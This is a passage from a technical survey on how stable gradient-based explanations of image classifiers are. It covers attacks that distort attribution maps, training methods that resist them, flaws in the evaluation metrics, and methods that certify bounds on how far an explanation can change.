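where $\phi$ is the attribution and $D$ measures how different two maps are. The search takes repeated small steps that increase $D$, and moves the image back whenever it leaves the permitted region. Because $\phi$ already contains a gradient, each step needs a second derivative, and for the scores of a ReLU network this is zero almost everywhere. Attackers get round the problem by replacing ReLU during the search with softplus,

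$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(v)=\frac1\beta\log\big(1+e^{\beta v}\big),$$

a smooth curve that approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows.

Ghorbani and colleagues' top-k attack lowers the scores of the features that originally ranked highest. An attack by Dombrowski and colleagues instead moves the attribution map towards a target the attacker chooses, while keeping the network's outputs close to their original values. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) applies this attack to photographs of three different birds, each explained by a different method, with the same target map for all three. The network still classifies every bird correctly.

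Dombrowski and colleagues traced the weakness to curvature. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) restates Dombrowski et al.'s theorem that, in a network using softplus with parameter $\beta$, the gradient changes between nearby inputs by at most $\beta C$ times the distance between them, measured along the surface of the function, where $C$ depends on the weights. For example, replacing ReLU with softplus in $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ gives a function with gradient $\tanh(\beta x/2)$. Between $x=-0.1$ and $x=0.1$, this gradient changes by 1.97 if $\beta=50$, almost the full jump of 2 under ReLU, but by only 0.10 if $\beta=1$. A small $\beta$ makes the explanation more stable but takes the function further from the ReLU original.

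### Measuring the change

Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring features that two attribution maps have in common. Two unrelated maps of a 784-pixel digit share about 13% of their top 100 pixels by chance, so a measured overlap should be compared with that baseline.

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of all feature pairs that both maps put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the windflower it was 0.26, so about 63% of the pairs kept their order, compared with 50% for unrelated maps. Chen and colleagues chose it over Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks themselves, because Spearman's was often high for maps that looked very different.

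Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two maps. It ignores the overall size of the scores, which suits heat maps because software usually rescales them before display.

### Penalising the worst change in Integrated Gradients

Chen and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss $\ell$:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E\Big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big)\Big].$$

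Here Integrated Gradients explains the change in the loss between an image $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$, and $s$ measures the size of that explanation. In the IG-NORM version, $s$ is the sum of the absolute values of the attribution scores. Each training step first searches for the $x'$ with the largest penalty, then updates the weights to reduce the whole objective at that point.

If $s$ adds up the scores without taking absolute values and $\lambda=1$, completeness turns the objective into

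$$\ell(x,y)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x',y)-\ell(x,y)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x',y).$$

Adversarial training, as Madry and colleagues formulated it, perturbs each image to raise the loss as far as possible, then trains on the perturbed image. It therefore controls the total of the attribution scores, but large positive and negative scores can still cancel. IG-SUM-NORM adds a penalty on the absolute values of the scores to the adversarial loss. For a one-layer classifier with a suitable loss, Chen and colleagues prove that the absolute-value penalty and adversarial training are the same objective, because the worst perturbation moves every feature in the direction that raises the loss, so no scores cancel.

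The penalty measures the size of the gradients near an image, which is not quite the same as how much they change. For a linear loss $w\cdot x$, the gradient map is identical everywhere, but the penalty is still $\epsilon\|w\|_1$.

IG-SUM-NORM did help in practice. On MNIST, top-100 overlap under attack was 46.6% after ordinary training, 62.6% after adversarial training and 72.5% after training with IG-SUM-NORM. On Fashion-MNIST, which has photographs of clothes in the same format, the figures were 39.0%, 46.1% and 72.1%. IG-SUM-NORM reduced accuracy on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images from 90.9% to 85.4%, about the same loss as with adversarial training.

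The training takes a lot of computation. For MNIST, the search took 40 steps per batch with 10 gradients each, and the update used another 50. That made about 450 gradients per batch, which software then had to differentiate again. Training also became unstable as networks got deeper. Even on MNIST, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Wang and colleagues later tried IG-NORM on a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10. It gave the most stable explanations of the methods they compared, but the network reached only 49.5% accuracy on its training data, compared with 82.9% for the adversarially trained network.

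### Making the gradient resemble the image

Singh and colleagues start from the observation that adversarially trained networks tend to have gradients that look like the input. Write $g(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le 2\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\epsilon}\|g(x+\delta')-(x+\delta')\|+\epsilon.$$

If the gradient closely matches the image at every nearby input, it can't change much, because the image hardly changes. Taken literally the condition is very strict, since the gradient would have to match the image in size as well as pattern. Their method, attributional robustness training or ART, therefore uses the cosine distance $d$ and brings in the gradient $g^{*}$ of the highest-scoring wrong class:

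$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\Big(1+\exp\big[d(g(x),x)-d(g^{*}(x),x)\big]\Big).$$

$L_{\text{attr}}$ is small when the correct class's gradient lines up with the image and the other class's gradient doesn't. For each batch, ART starts from a random perturbation and takes three steps that increase $L_{\text{attr}}$, keeping each pixel value within 8/255 of the original. It then updates the weights on the ordinary loss plus half of $L_{\text{attr}}$. ART uses softplus with $\beta=50$ to provide the second derivatives needed to optimize $L_{\text{attr}}$.

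On CIFAR-10, top-100 overlap was 40.3% after ordinary training, 69.0% after adversarial training and 92.9% with ART. ART was more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images (89.8% against 87.3%) but less accurate under an attack on predictions (37.6% against 44.1%). When Singh and colleagues added the adversarial loss to ART, accuracy under attack rose to 52.3% and overlap fell to 74.2%, so there is a partial trade-off between robust predictions and robust attributions.

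The inequality explains little of this success. Minimising its right-hand side directly gave an overlap of 68.4%, worse than the 74.8% from penalising the change in the gradient. Replacing Euclidean with cosine distance raised the overlap to 91.3%.

ART rewards gradients that look like the input image, so a heat map that traces the object is weaker evidence of which parts decided the class. In tests on bird photographs, boxes drawn around the gradient map located the bird 82.7% of the time with ART and 50.2% with ordinary training. ART's maps are more useful for finding birds, but they may trace the whole bird even when the network recognises the species by its beak alone.

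### Penalising curvature

The change in a smooth function's gradient over a short distance $\delta$ is roughly at most $\delta$ times the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Smooth Surface Regularization, from Wang and colleagues, penalises that eigenvalue for the training loss. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, the Hessian has the exact form

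$$H=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the class scores and $p$ the vector of predicted probabilities. Its non-zero eigenvalues equal those of a matrix with one row per class, so for CIFAR-10 the method needs a 10 × 10 matrix instead of one with 3,072 rows.

All the curvature in this formula comes from the softmax. A ReLU network's gradient is unstable because it jumps at the borders between linear regions, and the formula leaves out these jumps. The penalty can also fall without any improvement in the explanation. With two classes and a margin of 5, doubling both scores reduces the penalty about 37-fold, but the gradient map of each score keeps the same pattern.

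The measured gain was moderate. Wang and colleagues attacked gradient maps on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits from 2/255 to 16/255. Averaged over that range on a logarithmic scale, the cosine distance under the top-k attack was 0.23 after ordinary training, 0.18 after adversarial training and 0.15 with the curvature penalty. Training took 0.18 hours per epoch with the penalty, 0.24 with adversarial training and 0.44 with IG-NORM.

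### How much adversarial training already does

Chen et al. and Singh et al. both tested on German traffic signs (GTSRB) and a set of flower photographs, with the same attack settings. Singh et al. copied the earlier IG-NORM results into their table but used a much larger network, Wide ResNet-28-10, for the other results. The table below gives top-k overlap under attack, with $k=100$ for signs and $k=1{,}000$ for flowers.

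| Training | Network | Traffic signs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | small ResNet | 54.2% | 8.1% |
| Adversarial | small ResNet | 68.9% | 55.9% |
| IG-NORM | small ResNet | 74.8% | 64.7% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | small ResNet | 74.0% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | Wide ResNet | 68.7% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial | Wide ResNet | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| ART | Wide ResNet | 92.0% | 79.8% |

Changing the network and its training settings raised the result for plain adversarial training by 17 points on signs and 25 on flowers. Both gains are larger than any difference between training methods on the same network, excluding ordinary training. ART's lead over IG-NORM is therefore weak evidence that ART is the better method. Within each network, the specialised methods beat adversarial training by 5 to 10 points, except on flowers in the Wide ResNet, where adversarial training did slightly better than ART. The flower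 test set has only 136 images, too few for a one-point gap to be meaningful.

Adversarial training isn't always a safe substitute for ART. On photographs of house numbers, it lowered top-100 overlap from 60.4% with ordinary training to 39.7%. ART raised the overlap only slightly, to 61.4%, but it raised Kendall's correlation from 0.57 to 0.73.

### Raising the learning rate

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues proposed getting robust attributions from ordinary training with a larger learning rate. The idea relies on a stability limit of gradient descent. For a single weight $w$ with loss $\tfrac12aw^2$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta a$, so $w$ diverges if the curvature $a$ exceeds $2/\eta$. Training at a high learning rate can therefore settle only where the loss is fairly flat in the weights.

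The next step connects weights to inputs. A first layer computes $Wx$. Moving the input by $\delta$ has the same effect as adding $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$ to $W$, a change of size at most $\|W\|_2\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. A network that is insensitive to small changes in its weights must then be fairly insensitive to small changes in its input too. Earlier theorems extend this to all layers and give, for a squared loss,

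$$\text{input curvature}\;\le\;\frac{2}{\eta\,c},$$

where $c$ compares the size of each layer's input with the layer's weights and its sensitivity to the image.

The argument assumes a constant learning rate, training close to convergence, and a $c$ that doesn't fall as the rate rises. It doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The proof that a higher rate lowers the curvature itself, and not just this bound, also has a gap. Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that the bound gets tighter as the rate rises, but this works against their conclusion, because a bound that is getting tighter can fall while the curvature rises. With $c=1$, for example, a higher rate could lower the bound from 200 to 20 while the true curvature rises from 10 to 15. The theory makes the effect plausible, but the case for it depends on the experiments.

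The main experiments used Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and trained each network from scratch. For ResNet-50, the learning rate was raised from 0.005 to 0.5. A vision transformer, ViT-B/16, became unstable at a single high rate, so its body was trained at 0.1 and its final classifier at 0.01, compared with 0.001 for the baseline. Sensitivity in the table is the distance between the gradient maps before and after an attack, with each map scaled to length 1. It ranges from 0 to 2, apart from a tiny correction for changes in the output.

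| Training | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | one forward and one backward pass |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | same |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about four times as long |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | two passes each way |
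| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 | two passes each way |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | same as ordinary |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network to keep its loss low under the worst small change to its weights. Training with a high learning rate matched the explicit gradient penalty in sensitivity, came within a point of its accuracy and added almost no computation.

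The adversarial-training row is weak evidence about adversarial training as normally used, because it allowed perturbations of only 0.0001 for ResNet-50, on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The usual 8/255 is more than a thousand times larger after the same scaling. The transformers used ReLU activations except in the smooth-activation row, which used GELU, the usual choice for a ViT. That model is therefore close to a standard ViT, and its sensitivity was already 0.07, so the gain from a high learning rate on an ordinary ViT is mainly in accuracy.

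The ResNet-50 result has a more serious problem. Mehrpanah and colleagues also measured sensitivity to random perturbations. For the network trained at the high learning rate it was 0.15, higher than the 0.10 that the attack achieved. If the random perturbations were no larger than those the attack could use, the attack missed larger changes that random noise produced, possibly because it took only ten steps of size 0.01 with a permitted radius of 1. If each step had length 0.01, the attack covered at most a tenth of that radius. Under random noise, the high learning rate lowered sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.15, a reduction of about a third, compared with the sixfold reduction in the table.

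On smaller datasets, the benefit of a higher learning rate was uneven. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, it reduced the sensitivity of gradient maps from 0.35 to 0.24 but increased that of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.14. Adversarial training reduced the sensitivity of gradient maps further, to 0.18. Anyone training a network can easily try a higher learning rate first, but should check its effect on the explanations they plan to use.

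### Attention maps

Users of transformers often read the attention weights as an explanation. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that curvature doesn't govern the stability of these attention maps. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, and how far they can move depends on how concentrated they can become. If attention has to stay nearly uniform, no attack can shift it much. A high learning rate enlarges the query and key matrices, which allows sharper attention and can make the maps less stable.

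On Imagenette with softmax attention, the high rate raised the sensitivity of attention rollout, which combines the maps of all layers, from 0.12 to 0.35, but left that of the last layer's map at 0.14. When Mehrpanah and colleagues removed the normalisation, the high rate lowered sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.17 for rollout and from 0.47 to 0.33 for the last layer's map. This supports their account of the cause, but both maps were still less stable than those of the ordinary softmax transformer at the low rate. Removing the normalisation also requires training a new model, because existing weights don't fit the changed attention.

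### Changing the explanation method instead

Another 2026 proposal leaves the network alone. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the same path from baseline to input as Integrated Gradients. At each step along it they divide the change in the output among the features with weights

$$w_i=\frac{e^{g_i^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{g_j^2/\tau}},$$

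where $g_i$ is the gradient for feature $i$ and $\tau$ is a temperature. A higher $\tau$ makes the weights more equal and less dependent on the gradient. They report stability about 47 times better on average than the next-best method, across eleven networks, with negligible extra computation.

Part of that stability comes from making the scores less informative. For $f=x_1-\tfrac12x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients gives scores of $1$ and $-\tfrac12$. With $\tau=3$, the value Myana and colleagues found effective on several networks, the new method gives 0.28 and 0.22, so $x_2$ gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. As $\tau$ grows, both scores approach ¼ whatever the gradients are. The method did about as well as the best rivals on tests that remove or restore pixels in order of importance, but those tests use only the ranking,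 which can be right even when the scores are nearly equal.

Their theorem bounds the part of the change that comes from the weights by an amount proportional to $1/\tau$, but it assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz with constant $L_g$. Myana and colleagues suggest that 1-Lipschitz networks would make the bound computable. However, the 1-Lipschitz constraint bounds only the Lipschitz constant of the network's output and not $L_g$, which may be infinite.

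### What the metrics get wrong

Suppose a heat map is a bright vertical line, one pixel wide and 100 pixels high. If the line moves one pixel to the right, top-100 overlap falls from 100% to zero and the cosine distance rises from 0 to 1, although readers would draw the same conclusion from the map. If the bright area is a 10 × 10 square, the same shift leaves an overlap of 90%. Kamath and colleagues criticise the standard metrics for penalising harmless shifts like this. The example also shows that training can improve a score just by producing blockier maps. Counting a pixel as matched if a top pixel in the other map lies within a short distance would remove the penalty, but someone measuring the edge of a tumour may care about those few pixels.

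Different metrics can also give opposite impressions of how robust an attribution method is. Wang and colleagues tested a variant of SmoothGrad that averages gradients over uniform instead of Gaussian noise. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, its average top-20 overlap under attack was 98%, compared with 17% for the plain gradient. But its cosine distance was 0.22, almost the same as the plain gradient's 0.23.

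Robustness scores should be reported with the network's accuracy, because a network can score well even when its predictions are poor. When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus ($\beta=1$) in a trained ResNet-50, sensitivity dropped to 0.00 and accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. For an input of zero, this softplus outputs 0.69 where ReLU outputs 0, and such errors accumulate across layers. Wang and colleagues' results for IG-NORM raise the same concern to a lesser degree.

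### Stronger attacks

An attack gives only a lower bound on how much an explanation can change, just as a sampled Jacobian norm does for $L$. A weak attack makes a network look robust, and the choice of attack can change which training method scores better. In Wang and colleagues' tests on gradient maps, the top-k attack left an average overlap of 23% for networks trained with the curvature penalty and 14% for adversarially trained networks. Under Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, adversarial training scored higher, with 35% against 27% for the curvature penalty.

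Most evaluations run a standard attack with fixed settings, whereas an adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. The obvious weak point here is the second derivative, which guides the search. For the log-probability, it nearly vanishes when softmax probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and automatic differentiation ignores the jumps in the gradient at ReLU borders. In both cases the search lacks a useful gradient, though the explanation may still be easy to change. An adaptive test would attack the class scores, use softplus with several values of $\beta$ during the search, check every result on the real network, and include a gradient-free search. Singh and colleagues ran a gradient-free attack and a 500-step attack against ART's predictions, and accuracy hardly changed, but these tests don't show that its explanations are robust.

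Two simpler checks are worth running every time. Random perturbations of the same size should never change the map more than the attack does, and adding steps or restarts to the attack should eventually stop changing the result. Chen and colleagues found that their attack gave different results on each run because of how graphics processors order their arithmetic, so they ran it three times per image and kept the worst result. If a network passes all of these checks, its explanations have held up on the tested images against the attacks tried, but another image, or a better search on the same ones, could still give a very different map.

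## Certifying how far an explanation can move

Ruling out a better attack requires a proof. For gradient maps, the most direct proof is an upper bound on curvature. If every activation is smooth, we can compute this bound layer by layer, but it grows with depth even faster than the bound on predictions. Other methods bound the gradient only near one image, or smooth the map. So far, these methods have certified either small networks or fairly weak properties of large ones.

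### A composition rule for curvature

Split a network into a first part $h$ and a second part $g$. Write $L(h)$ for the Lipschitz constant of $h$ and $C(h)$ for the Lipschitz constant of its Jacobian, which is the curvature when there is a single output. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is $J_g(h(x))\,J_h(x)$. Its change between inputs $x$ and $y$ splits into two terms:

$$J_g(h(x))\big[J_h(x)-J_h(y)\big]+\big[J_g(h(x))-J_g(h(y))\big]J_h(y).$$

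The first term has norm at most $L(g)\,C(h)\,\|x-y\|$. In the second, the bracket is at most $C(g)\,\|h(x)-h(y)\|\le C(g)\,L(h)\,\|x-y\|$, and $J_h(y)$ contributes another factor of $L(h)$. Therefore

$$C(g\circ h)\le C(g)\,L(h)^2+L(g)\,C(h).$$

Applying the rule repeatedly to $K$ layers with Lipschitz bounds $\ell_k$ and curvatures $c_k$ gives

$$C\le\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\Big(\prod_{j<k}\ell_j\Big)^2\prod_{j>k}\ell_j.$$

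Take 20 layers, each with curvature 1. If every layer norm is 1, all the products are 1 and the bound is 20. If every norm is 1.5, the bound is

$$1.5^{19}\times\frac{1.5^{20}-1}{0.5}\approx1.5\times10^7.$$

The product bound on the same network's predictions is only $1.5^{20}\approx3{,}325$. Each extra layer multiplies the prediction bound by 1.5 and the curvature bound by about 2.25. The last layer accounts for a third of the curvature bound, because the squared norms of the 19 layers before it multiply its curvature.

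A layer with norm 1 and curvature 1 is easy to build from an orthogonal matrix followed by softplus with $\beta=4$, since the slope of softplus changes at a rate of at most $\beta/4$. But even a bound of 20 gives a weak certificate. Suppose the gradient at an image has length 1, the most this network allows, and a user wants the cosine between the old and new maps to stay above 0.9. The certified radius is then $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}/20\approx0.022$. At the usual radius of 36/255, the bound allows the gradient to change by 2.8, which is more than the largest possible difference of 2 between two gradients of length at most 1.

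The rule doesn't apply to ReLU layers, because their curvature has no finite bound. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) instead counts the ReLU kinks between the two inputs and bounds the gradient's jump at each one by the product of all the layers' weight norms. This helps very little, because any two gradients differ by at most twice that product, so counting kinks doesn't tighten the bound once the path crosses two of them.

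Smooth activations also conflict with the designs that make a 1-Lipschitz network's bound tight. MaxMin preserves the length of the gradient, but the gradient jumps when two values change order. With one input, a function whose slope is always 1 or $-1$ is either linear or has a slope that jumps between the two.

### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, train networks to reduce both ingredients of the rule, the curvature of the activations and the norms of the linear layers. They replace ReLU with a centred softplus,

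$$s_0(v)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{1+e^{\beta v}}{2},$$

which approaches ReLU for large $\beta$ and the straight line $v/2$ for small $\beta$. Centring keeps the output at zero for an input of zero, whereas $n$ copies of ordinary softplus in a row would output $\log(n+1)/\beta$. Each activation layer learns its own $\beta$, spectral normalisation sets the norms of the convolutions to 1, and each batch normalisation layer has a learned limit $\gamma$ on its norm. The training penalty adds up the $\beta$ values and the logarithms of the $\gamma$ values, because multiplying the $\gamma$ values would make the penalty grow exponentially with depth.

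Normalised curvature is the spectral norm of the Hessian of the loss, divided by the length of the loss gradient plus a small constant $\epsilon$. Dividing by the gradient's length stops a network from appearing smoother merely because its outputs are smaller. The table gives the normalised curvature of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, averaged over test images.

| Training | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per epoch |
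|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 270.9 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 70.4 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 69.5 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 89.5 | 77.2% | 270 |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 25.3 | 77.3% | 350 |
| Adversarial | 63.8 | 77.0% | 500 |

The new layers alone did no better than softplus with weight decay, a simpler method from *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*. Combining them with a gradient penalty reduced curvature more than tenfold with almost no loss of accuracy. Under random noise, the combined network's gradients changed about a tenth as much as the ordinary network's.

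These measurements don't guarantee a limit on how far an explanation can move. Srinivas and colleagues prove that if the normalised curvature never exceeds $\kappa$, moving the input by $r$ changes the gradient by at most $r\kappa e^{r\kappa}$ times its length. If the average of 25.3 were the maximum, the change would be at most about a third of the gradient's length at a distance of 0.01. At a distance of 36/255, the limit would be more than 100 times the gradient's length.

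The layerwise bound on normalised curvature can't supply the missing maximum, because it fails when the contributions of different units cancel. For example, $\mathrm{softplus}(x)+\mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ has zero gradient at $x=0$ but a second derivative of $\beta/2$. Its normalised curvature at that point is $\beta/(2\epsilon)$, which grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, while the layerwise bound stays finite. The composition rule for ordinary curvature avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by the gradient.

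### A proven curvature bound

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the composition rule and use it to compute curvature bounds for whole networks. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had bounded the Lipschitz constant of the first $k$ layers by multiplying layer norms, and noted that this bound was likely to be loose for very deep networks. Entesari and colleagues replace the product with a tighter bound that splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder.

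An anchored Lipschitz constant fixes one of the two inputs and lets only the other vary. This suits explanations, since the question is usually how far the map for one particular image can move. For example, the anchored constant of tanh at 2 is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1. In the composition rule, anchoring replaces $L(h)^2$ with the product of $\|J_h(x)\|_2$ and the anchored constant of $h$ at $x$, which can be much smaller.

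Entesari and colleagues apply the bound to predictions. Suppose the top score leads a rival by $m$, and the lead has a gradient of length $G$ at this image and curvature at most $C$. The rival can't overtake within the radius $r$ that solves

$$Gr+\tfrac12Cr^2=m.$$

For a 1-Lipschitz network with $m=0.2$, the ordinary margin formula certifies a radius of 0.141. If $G=0.5$ and $C=2$, the new formula certifies 0.262, because the network is flatter at this image than the Lipschitz bound requires. If $C=20$ instead, the radius falls to 0.119.

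On CIFAR-10, a network of six dense layers with 4 million parameters reached 62.1% ordinary accuracy when trained with a penalty on the curvature bound. Its certified accuracy was 52.1% at radius 36/255 and 29.2% at 108/255, compared with 42.7% and 12.6% for the same network trained with an earlier Lipschitz-based method. Adding the curvature penalty to a small 1-Lipschitz SLL network raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 26.5% to 31.6% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 57.2% to 53.2%. Larger 1-Lipschitz networks have certified accuracy over 70% at 36/255, so the curvature method isn't competitive for certifying predictions at this scale.

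A curvature bound also limits how far a gradient map can move, but Entesari and colleagues don't report that limit for their networks. When every layer is 1-Lipschitz, their curvature bound is the sum of the layer curvatures, as in the example with a bound of 20. A 1-Lipschitz network with smooth activations is therefore the natural starting point for certifying gradient maps in deeper networks.

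### Bounding the gradient near one input

Interval arithmetic can bound the gradient over a small region without using curvature, so it also works for ReLU networks. *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) starts with a range for every pixel and calculates a range for every unit, layer by layer. These ranges bound the activation slopes. A second pass, from the output back to the input, multiplies the ranges of slopes and weights to get lower and upper bounds for each entry of the gradient. The calculation takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

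Take the one-input network

$$f(x)=3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+0.5)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Within 0.2 of $x=0$, the first unit is always on and the second always off, so the gradient is always 3. Within 1.2, each unit can be on or off, and the method gives a range from $-2$ to 3, although the true gradients are only 0, 1 and 3. A gradient of $-2$ would require the second unit to be on and the first off. No input produces this combination, but interval arithmetic includes it because it treats the units as independent. These errors build up from layer to layer, so the bounds still loosen with depth even though the method avoids the product of norms.

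Wicker and colleagues narrow the gradient's ranges during training by adding the total width of those ranges to the loss. This makes the network closer to linear around each training image. In the extreme, the penalty produces a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere.

The largest networks tested were small convolutional networks with just over half a million parameters, applied to medical images of 28 × 28 pixels. The certificates cover changes of up to 0.025 in every pixel value, or about six brightness levels out of 255. In the main tests, only networks trained with the new penalty received meaningful certificates. Accuracy fell by about 5% on skin images and 3% on chest X-rays. On images of blood cells, the share with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell by 20%.

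These certificates show that no allowed change can make the gradient map match any of 20 target patterns, each a small square near a corner of the image. The map could still change substantially without matching a target, so the ranges themselves are more informative. On chest X-rays, their average width was 10.2 after ordinary training and 0.026 after training for certified predictions. The new penalty made them about a hundred times narrower still. Training for certified predictions provided much of the benefit here, as adversarial training did in the attack-based tests.

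The same method can bound the effect of changing the weights, and was tested on changes of up to 2.5% in each weight. It doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, and Wicker and colleagues say it can't scale to networks such as VGG16 because the errors in the ranges become too large.

### Smoothing the map

Randomised smoothing treats the network as a black box, so its guarantees, such as the bound Wang and colleagues proved for SmoothGrad, don't depend on depth. Another approach certifies only which pixels rank highest. The first such certificates, by Levine and colleagues in 2019, guaranteed a minimum overlap between the top-ranked features before and after an attack. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) object that one number for a whole image doesn't show which pixels are stable, and that a few unstable pixels can lower it a great deal. Their paper, *Pixel-level Certified Explanations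 via Randomized Smoothing*, certifies each pixel separately.

Their method computes attribution maps for 100 noisy copies of an image and marks the top $K$% of pixels in each map as important. If a pixel gets the same mark with probability above $\tau$, its label in the smoothed map can't change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is $0.15\times0.674\approx0.10$. The method leaves the remaining pixels without a label. Because it estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

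Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16. On a ResNet-18, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, calculated at the input, had close to 0% of their pixels certified. RISE had the most certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers by rules that preserve its total. Khan and colleagues had found RISE the least stable of three explainers, but they measured how far the scores moved, while Anani and colleagues checked only whether a pixel stayed in the top group.

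A map can have a high certification rate without being useful. Plain gradients calculated at the last convolutional layer of the ResNet-18 had one of the highest rates but produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To detect such cases, Anani and colleagues put four photographs of different classes into a grid and checked whether the certified pixels fell on the photograph of the class being explained. The plain gradients did no better than chance. With RISE and LRP, nearly all the certified pixels fell on the correct photograph when the method kept only the top 10% of pixels.

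The certificate applies to the smoothed map, not the map of the original image. Noise of 0.15 moves a 224 × 224 colour image a distance of about 58, while the guarantee covers a distance of only 0.10, less than the usual 36/255 (about 0.14).

The table compares the largest networks and radii these methods have reached. The radius for the curvature bound is from the tests on predictions.

| Method | What the proof covers | Largest network | Radius |
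|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature bound (Entesari and colleagues) | size of any change in the gradient | 4 million parameters | 108/255, Euclidean |
| Gradient ranges (Wicker and colleagues) | limits on each gradient entry | just over half a million parameters | 0.025 per pixel value |
| Smoothed ranking (Anani and colleagues) | whether a pixel stays in the top group, with 99.9% confidence | ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16 | 0.10, Euclidean |

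In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* listed certifying a bounded change in an attribution map as an open question. This understates the results for small networks, but there is still no useful deterministic certificate for the gradient map of a full-size ImageNet classifier.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves instead that an attack which changes the prediction can't completely hide the features it altered, though the explanation may change. The proof covers classifiers that take a vote among many predictions, each made from a random group of features. An attacker who alters a few features can influence only the groups that contain at least one of them. The attack changes the winning class only if it flips enough of those groups' votes, which also makes the altered features important to the new prediction. The proof gives a minimum number of altered features that must appear among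 the top-ranked ones.

### Attribution to training examples

Some attributions score training examples instead of input features, to show which examples a prediction depends on. In December 2025, Li, Li and Chen (2025), in *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, tried to certify the rankings produced by one such method, TRAK. It describes each example $z$ by a vector $\phi(z)$ of gradients with respect to the network's parameters, and scores training example $z_i$ for a test example $z$ as

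$$\phi(z)^\top Q^{-1}\phi(z_i),$$

where $Q$ is roughly the covariance matrix of these vectors over the training set. The inverse gives the most weight to directions in which the data vary least. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the test example's values are 1 and 0.01, one standard deviation in each. Changing the training example's first feature by 0.01 changes the score by 0.01. The same change in the second feature changes it by 1.

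This imbalance made the Euclidean bound vacuous. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$ was about 271,000 times the smallest, and the Lipschitz constant for the scores was $7.71\times10^7$. The resulting intervals were so wide that they certified 0% of ranking pairs. Li and colleagues then measured distance as

$$\sqrt{(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))^\top Q^{-1}(\phi(z)-\phi(z'))},$$

which counts a step as longer in directions where the data vary little. The constant fell to $1.01\times10^6$, and 68.7% of the pairs received certificates. The looseness here came from the covariance matrix and not from multiplying layers, so a better layerwise bound wouldn't have helped.

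The new metric changes which perturbations count as small, so the 76-fold reduction doesn't mean that the scores became 76 times more stable. In the two-feature example, a distance of 0.01 allows the first feature to change by 0.01 but the second by only 0.0001. This metric makes sense if realistic changes to the data follow its natural variation, but it gives less protection against someone who deliberately changes the low-variance features. The 68.7% also has no stated radius, and any finite constant can certify every pair with unequal scores if the radius is small enough.

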